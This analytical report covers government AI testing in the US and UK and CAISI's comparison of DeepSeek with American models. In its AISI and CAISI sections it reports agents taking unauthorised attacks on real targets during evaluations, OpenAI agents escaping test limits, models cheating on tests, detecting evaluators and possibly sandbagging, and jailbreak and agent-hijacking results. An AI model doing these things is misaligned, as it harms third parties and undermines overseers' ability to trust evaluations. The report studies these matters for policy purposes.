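It has to write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems more advanced than any that exist, forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and propose safeguards that keep appropriate human decision-making in military use. It must also assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and work out defences, though the act names no country.

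The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Most of the other members are senior officers and Pentagon officials, so AI companies have much less representation than they had on the commission. But the Pentagon has a different conflict of interest, because it will be judging rivals whose strength affects its own budget.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It need only meet once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before it reports. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the difficult questions.

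Senator Jim Banks tried to make the task more specific in a letter his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI, in both model performance and the computing power used for training. He also asked how reliable such estimates were, what information would improve them, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese project. Finally, he asked whether one side could gain a lasting lead if AI systems became good enough to speed up AI research.

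These questions improve on the evidence of 2018 because they cover the AI systems themselves and the uncertainty in any comparison. Answering them will take intelligence work as well as testing, because some concern models that Chinese developers have not released.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027, so Congress must renew it or order another review if it wants the comparison to continue. Drafts of the next defence act already include provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities.

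## The British institute and the argument for building capacity quickly

The American commission closed in 2021 without testing any AI systems itself. Two years later Britain set up a body to test them, although Parliament had passed no law on frontier models and still hasn't. The government was betting that it was better to learn to test models before working out the rules.

### From taskforce to institute

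In April 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The government promised to develop Britain's own capabilities in this technology and to work on safety. Under its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce focused on the dangers of the most capable models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park.

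The early progress reports covered recruitment as much as testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that by February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers since October, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and an office in San Francisco, and had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free. At about this size, it described itself as a startup in government, with substantial funding and "priority access to top models". A 2026 Associated Press comparison with CAISI implies AISI now receives about $80 million a year.

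In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety, though no law required it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In return for access, AISI's specialists look for faults in the companies' products and tell them what they find.

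AISI belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke the department up. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that a new AI Taskforce took over responsibility for AISI under Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, who answers directly to Burnham.

### What ministers wanted from it

Ministers have most often said they want to protect the public. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using AI. Sunak had given another reason three years earlier, when he said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models and that the country shouldn't rely on companies "marking their own homework".

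Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Later ministers still wanted Britain to lead but said less about regulation. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall proposed working with countries such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She said many countries wanted to learn from AISI.

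Leading in AI safety is a different goal from leading in AI. A country can run excellent tests without owning a leading developer, as Britain does. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Ministers have pursued both goals, and the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one praising AISI and then announcing £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware. The goals can conflict, because a government that wants AI companies to invest has a reason not to annoy them with compulsory tests. They can also support each other. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests that Britain could sell AI assurance (testing and checking services) to other countries.

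Rivalry shaped the British programme less than it shaped the American commission or the responses to Japan in the 1980s. Britain acted after companies in the United States, an ally, had released products that millions of people were already using. It competed mainly for influence over how the world tests AI.

### The case for moving early

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that ordinary ways of governing technology struggle to keep up with AI. They proposed that governments invest in measuring and monitoring what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Their proposal was broader than AISI's work because it covered the whole field, not only the newest models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that, until recently, officials had learned about a new frontier model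 when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier.

The argument for building a testing body quickly has four premises:

1. AI capability advances faster than legislation.
2. A government needs years to assemble the expertise to measure it.
3. Companies grant access more readily at the start, before there is anything to argue about.
4. A crisis is a bad time to begin.

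If they are all true, a government should start testing before it knows exactly which rules it will need.

#### Capability and legislation

AISI measures the pace of progress by asking experts how long a person would need for each task, then finding the length of task that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. If a bill takes two years to become law, the tasks that models can complete would become eight times longer in that time at the slower rate, or about 34 times longer at the faster rate.

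One objection is that the tests are too immature to support such figures. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on how much computation a model may use changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Some of the measured acceleration could therefore come from the limits evaluators set.

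The reply is that testers can correct their methods much faster than Parliament can amend a law. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, moved on to hacking puzzles and then built simulated networks. But this justifies only testing, not delaying legislation, and three years after AISI's founding the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

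#### Expertise

AISI had more than 30 technical staff within about a year, despite paying less than industry, which partly contradicts the claim that expertise takes years to assemble. Good tests took longer to develop. The simulated corporate network AISI used in 2026 built on more than two years of easier tests.

Learning to run the tests safely took even longer. In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during what the AI Security Institute (AISI) called a routine cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident and later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. On October 1, AISI described changes to make its test environment more secure and said that work remained.

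This is a serious objection to building quickly, because the testing body itself exposed people to harm. But a government that started in 2026 would have faced the same models with less practice. The incident is better evidence for spending early on secure test environments than for delaying the whole programme.

#### Access

Companies cooperated early. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable.

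Four days before that statement, the American government had shown how easily it could cut off foreign access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In September Anthropic then announced its next model, Mythos 5.1, without giving AISI early access. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) presented the decision as Anthropic's own.

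Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave a fuller explanation. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The US government was thus treating early knowledge of a model as a national advantage, even over an ally.

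On October 12 Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He said he was very confident about testing the latest models, but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The Commons committee wants AISI to have statutory powers of access. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would make it harder for a company to refuse. But it couldn't make an American company hand over a model that Washington had told it to withhold, and the committee notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. AISI gained access by starting early, but neither its early start nor a British law can guarantee that it keeps that access.

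#### Crises and false reassurance

The events of April 2026 are the best evidence for starting before a crisis. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and eight days later two ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat from such models. AISI already had the tests and older models' scores for comparison, which a body founded that week would have lacked.

Official testing can also reassure people without good reason, because many will assume that a model is safe if they hear that the government has tested it. A deeper problem, described in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), is that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and access to their weights and training logs doesn't solve this. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs. The agent identified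 AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities.

AISI's defence is that it publishes the limits of its tests along with the scores. That helps careful readers, but a model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that completes a difficult attack without cheating is capable of it, whereas one that fails may have held back, or the testers may have given it too little computation or poor tools. AISI is therefore much better placed to warn that a model is dangerous than to declare it harmless.

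### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The institute sorts these challenges into four levels, from tasks for people with no training to tasks for experts. On the two harder levels, it ran each model five times and let it use up to 50 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task.

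Those challenges test skills separately, but a real attacker has to combine them. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result on The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model |
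|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Full takeovers in 10 attempts | 3 | 0 |

Three successes in ten attempts on one network are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A defender may not need a more precise estimate, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover.

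The results are less informative about well-protected networks. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but AISI couldn't say for sure how the model would do against strong defences.

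In April, Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part and never properly reached the equipment. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

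### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Before December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown most of its results only to the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report, published that month, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It was meant to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

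The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid progress in every field it tested. These are some of the main changes:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower, 2022 | 60% higher, 2025 |
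| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The biology questions were open-ended, and the experts scored only 38%. Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also studied what people could do with a model's help. It asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could also succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Models still struggled to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

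Self-replication means that a model copies itself onto other computers. The best models did well at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power, but poorly at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. It also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when told to, but AISI had not caught one doing it unprompted. It may have missed cases, because its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task.

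The report's findings on safeguards were mixed. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's refusals across many harmful requests, for every system they tested. But some models were becoming harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Protection depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

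AISI said the report was not meant to compare particular models or developers, and it left their names off its safeguard results. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek, by contrast, were meant to make such comparisons. The AISI report uses outside data to estimate that open-source models trail proprietary ones by four to eight months, but it doesn't present this gap as a contest between countries.

Because the report doesn't name the models, a hospital or bank choosing one can't tell which took 10 minutes to break. AISI may have judged that candid results justified this, since a company that expects public embarrassment has less reason to offer early access. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking much of the work, particularly as AISI withholds the details of its most hazardous tasks.

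### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. It also announced a team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

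He was largely right about the research, which has gone beyond security in the narrow sense. The Trends Report, published ten months later, covers loss of human control over AI, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million. In April it published a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

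The additions are easier to find than the cuts. AISI has since published work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Beaumont (2025), then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the mission had "sharpened". The main loss was a role the institute might have taken on later. Its old name might have led people to expect it to examine, for example, discrimination by AI systems used in hiring or welfare, which is not among the six areas the Trends Report lists.

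The new name may also have affected how other governments see the work. An institute that tests for security threats is easier to justify to defence and intelligence officials. But governments that treat a model's abilities as a security matter have a stronger reason to keep early access to themselves, as the White House tried to do in 2026.

### Effects on releases and policy

Most of the public evidence that AISI has changed products concerns fixes to flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The companies whose safeguards improved had added new layers of training and monitoring, and AISI had worked with several of them. It is hard to say how much these companies would have improved their safeguards without AISI.

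There is much less evidence that AISI has delayed or prevented a release. It has no power to do so. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users when it announced the model, before AISI published its evaluation. AISI's private tests may have contributed to that decision, but AISI doesn't claim in the published evaluation that they did.

The Mythos result more clearly affected what the government told people. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, linked the letter to AISI's finding that models such as Mythos were substantially more capable in cyber offence than any it had tested before (*Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The advice in AISI's evaluation was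 mostly familiar: installing security updates, controlling access and keeping good logs. Mythos also contributed to a larger change in American policy.

In October 2026 Narayan set up a task force to protect the British government's own systems from AI-driven attacks, after two pilots with frontier models had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), released jointly by the Cabinet Office, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, announced the wider package of measures.

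A government witness had earlier told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the plan was to build capability in the public sector first, particularly through AISI, and then move very quickly. Legislation, however, has been slow. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The business committee's report in November called for legal powers over access, compulsory reporting of incidents and the power to halt a model's deployment.

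AISI has become more openly critical of the state of the field. On November 30 it published a letter from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that AI could outpace human control, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. Such an agreement would have to include the United States and China, whose companies build most of the models AISI needs to see.

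## The American evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The American government's first comprehensive comparison of Chinese and American models therefore followed a release from a rival country, whereas Britain had begun testing models after companies in an allied country released powerful products.

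### The reaction to R1

Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had built R1 for a fraction of what its American competitors spent, and with far fewer Nvidia chips. DeepSeek also launched a free chatbot app, which soon topped app store rankings. IFP, a Washington think tank, told Congress that people had used it more than 800 million times in March.

People in the technology industry called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*. Much of the surprise was that a Chinese company had built an excellent model even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for more than two years. GZERO Media quoted Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought R1 showed the limits of these export controls,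 and Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University, who thought the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

Anyone could download R1 and test how good it was, unlike the Japanese plan that had alarmed Washington in the 1980s. But many of the early warnings concerned DeepSeek's own service and its users' data. The security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). NASA and the Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Semafor reported that Senator Josh Hawley called for a law that could send Americans to prison for using Chinese open-source models.

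In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), which co-led the 2026 inquiry into Chinese models, called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security. It accused DeepSeek of sending app users' data to China and building its model with stolen American technology. It also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought the American lead was closer to three months than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed.

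### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of an international effort to develop best practices for reducing AI risks, according to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. The institute signed agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks.

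Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would keep much of the old work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines for measuring and improving security, and test for dangerous capabilities, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI must also measure American and adversary AI and the state of the competition. It must look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. Internationally, the old institute had worked on shared practices for governments, while CAISI would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The department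 used the word "safety" only in the institute's former name.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he wanted CAISI to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie's description fits the hazard testing, which survived, but doesn't account for the instruction to measure who is ahead.

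The White House made that instruction more specific in July. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, just as the country won the space race. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which helps to explain why CAISI later counted downloads as well as measuring ability. The plan also has a section on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

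Under the plan, CAISI had to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. In its summary of its tasks, CAISI also lists assessing American systems, but it mentions publication only for the Chinese ones. So before CAISI chose its tests, the administration had already decided to examine Chinese models and make the results public.

### How CAISI set up the comparison

CAISI published its 69-page report on September 30, 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models. CAISI tested R1, its updated version R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek had released in August.

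The four American models served different purposes. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 represented the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the closest American equivalent to DeepSeek's models in availability, because it is open-weight, meaning people can download its weights and run it themselves. CAISI compared V3.1's costs with those of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, because the two performed about equally well.

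Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists public benchmarks for software engineering, general knowledge and mathematics. CAISI also built private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, and wrote its own test of political content because no standard one existed.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It couldn't do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers have not released the weights. Because CAISI did not test DeepSeek's service, its report can address only some of the fears about DeepSeek.

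Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* distinguishes three ways to use the company's models. Using the app or connecting software to DeepSeek's servers sends data to China, while running the weights on a private computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. A business that rents the model from another hosting company depends on that host for privacy. CAISI's method therefore measures how the model behaves wherever it runs, but not what DeepSeek does with its users' data. It does not cover the database that Wiz found or the House committee's complaint about the app.

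Testing a downloaded model is an advantage in the political test because any evasion comes from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. A person who runs the model at home will therefore get the same evasive answer.

### Capability

CAISI later published comparable scores for eight of the benchmarks. These are the percentages of tasks that five of the models solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
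|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
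| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, by margins from less than 1 point on MMLU-Pro to more than 33 on Cybench. Among the other American models, Opus 4 lost to V3.1 on three tests and gpt-oss lost on six. On these tests, the American lead depended heavily on GPT-5, and the best open-weight model for many purposes was Chinese.

CAISI's main finding was that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Press accounts gave a range of 20% to 80%. These figures appear to be relative differences, not percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 percentage points, so it solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more. Tom's Hardware applied the range to American models in general,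 but the range covers only software and cyber tasks, where the gap was widest.

CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by using a solution it had found online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if CAISI had run each task only once, three false successes would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score, far less than its lead over V3.1.

DeepSeek had also improved quickly. V3.1, released seven months after R1, solved more than twice as many tasks as R1 on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's report didn't cover V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released the same week as the report.

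CAISI's scores for some models were lower than their developers' published scores, especially in software engineering. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* attributes the differences to factors such as chance, the tools each model had and the amount of text it could generate. The same factors could affect a comparison between countries, so a difference of a point or two in the table is hard to interpret.

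### Cost

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks. This surprised people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap.

CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks, not the price of a fixed amount of text. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and needs three million to finish a job, while another costs $2 per million and needs one million. The job costs $3 with the first model and $2 with the second. Ticong reported that CAISI's calculation included retries and the use of tools, which added to V3.1's cost.

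This is a sensible way to estimate what a customer will pay. Pairing V3.1 with GPT-5-mini was also reasonable, because a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the work. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* explains that CAISI matched the models by performance, not size. But the finding concerns one American model and one Chinese model, and CAISI's press release generalised it to say that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones.

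The result also depended on prices that soon changed. MEXC's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reports that DeepSeek's newer models performed as well as before at less than half the price. If V3.1 cost $100 for a set of tasks, GPT-5-mini would cost about $65. A DeepSeek model that used the same number of tokens as V3.1 at half the price would cost $50, making it cheaper than GPT-5-mini.

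CAISI based its comparison on the prices that companies charge for access through their servers. Organisations can also run DeepSeek's weights themselves, which they cannot do with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They then pay for hardware, electricity and staff instead, which could cost more or less, depending mainly on how busy the machines are.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI tested for two kinds of security failure, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) reads text from an attacker during a task and follows the instructions in it. For example, it might read a message and then send the user's password to a stranger. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get past the model's refusals to obtain something harmful.

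CAISI tested the models for hijacking with AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces, banks and other settings developed at ETH Zurich. CAISI had earlier used AgentDojo on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details inside the simulation.

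V3.1's absolute rates were also high, so the large ratio was not just the result of dividing by a figure close to zero. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts to make it do so, according to Daily Security Review, and the leading American model never did. A company that gave V3.1 access to its email would have needed strong safeguards around the model.

The jailbreaking gap was wider in absolute terms. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, on subjects such as hacking and harmful biology, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI measured whether the models complied, which doesn't by itself show how much their answers would have helped a criminal.

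### Chinese state narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. It checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's position. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models did.

The underlying rates were fairly low, even though CAISI had chosen the questions because they were sensitive. Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. For someone using the model to write software, these misleading answers matter much less than the hijacking result, but a school or news organisation would have more reason to worry about them.

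### Downloads

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, while downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had risen by 135%. MEXC notes that American companies still had the most downloads overall, so CAISI could also report that China lagged in adoption.

CAISI also found that developers had shared more modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face than of the models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. By March 2026, USCC had counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

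Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download may serve millions of customers while another is tried once and deleted. Query counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, are a closer measure. OpenRouter handled 97.5 million queries to V3.1 in the four weeks after the model's release, about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month. But these counts leave out the many users who go directly to a developer or run a model privately. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) advised policymakers to study in detail how people deploy Chinese models before acting.

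### Where Lutnick went further

Lutnick's statement accompanied the report, and it made three claims that the tests didn't establish.

His claim that American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", fairly describes GPT-5's cyber results. But the two sides scored almost the same on general knowledge, and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 in mathematics.

Lutnick also said the weaknesses showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models, all from DeepSeek, and none from China's other leading developers or from allies such as France and Canada. CAISI itself wrote that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk". According to iHLS, NIST also stressed that the results were preliminary and applied only to the conditions tested.

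In a post on X, he added that letting adversaries control AI posed serious risks. But DeepSeek can't withdraw or alter weights that someone has already downloaded. The company does control its own app, but CAISI hadn't examined it. The models could still contain a backdoor. CAISI had to consider that possibility under its new mandate, but it didn't announce finding one.

The stronger claims suited people who already wanted restrictions. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies called the models "Huawei on steroids", after the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the United States had banned. The hijacking results gave LaHood a good argument against government AI agents built on DeepSeek, but they have little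 bearing on an employee who asks the chatbot a question, where the main concern is where the data goes.

### Were the tests fair?

Hartford, who builds and releases open models, including some with the refusals removed, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has an interest in the reputation of open-weight AI, but several of his objections are still worth checking against what CAISI did.

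He complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek only with expensive proprietary models and left out open ones such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. He was wrong that all the models were proprietary, because gpt-oss is open-weight. But one model is a small sample of American open-weight AI. The selection also favoured the American side, because CAISI could take the best result from two American developers but had only one Chinese developer. The report left out Alibaba and Moonshot AI, as well as Google and xAI, so it is a good guide to DeepSeek but a weaker one to Chinese or American AI as a whole.

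Hartford also argued that CAISI had presented a weakness of all open-weight models as a Chinese one. CAISI's two security tests support different conclusions on this point. The twelvefold figure for hijacking compares DeepSeek only with GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI's full report describes gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, as at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, so the best DeepSeek model may have been about as secure as gpt-oss. Some of the twelvefold gap may therefore reflect a difference between leading proprietary models and open-weight models from any country.

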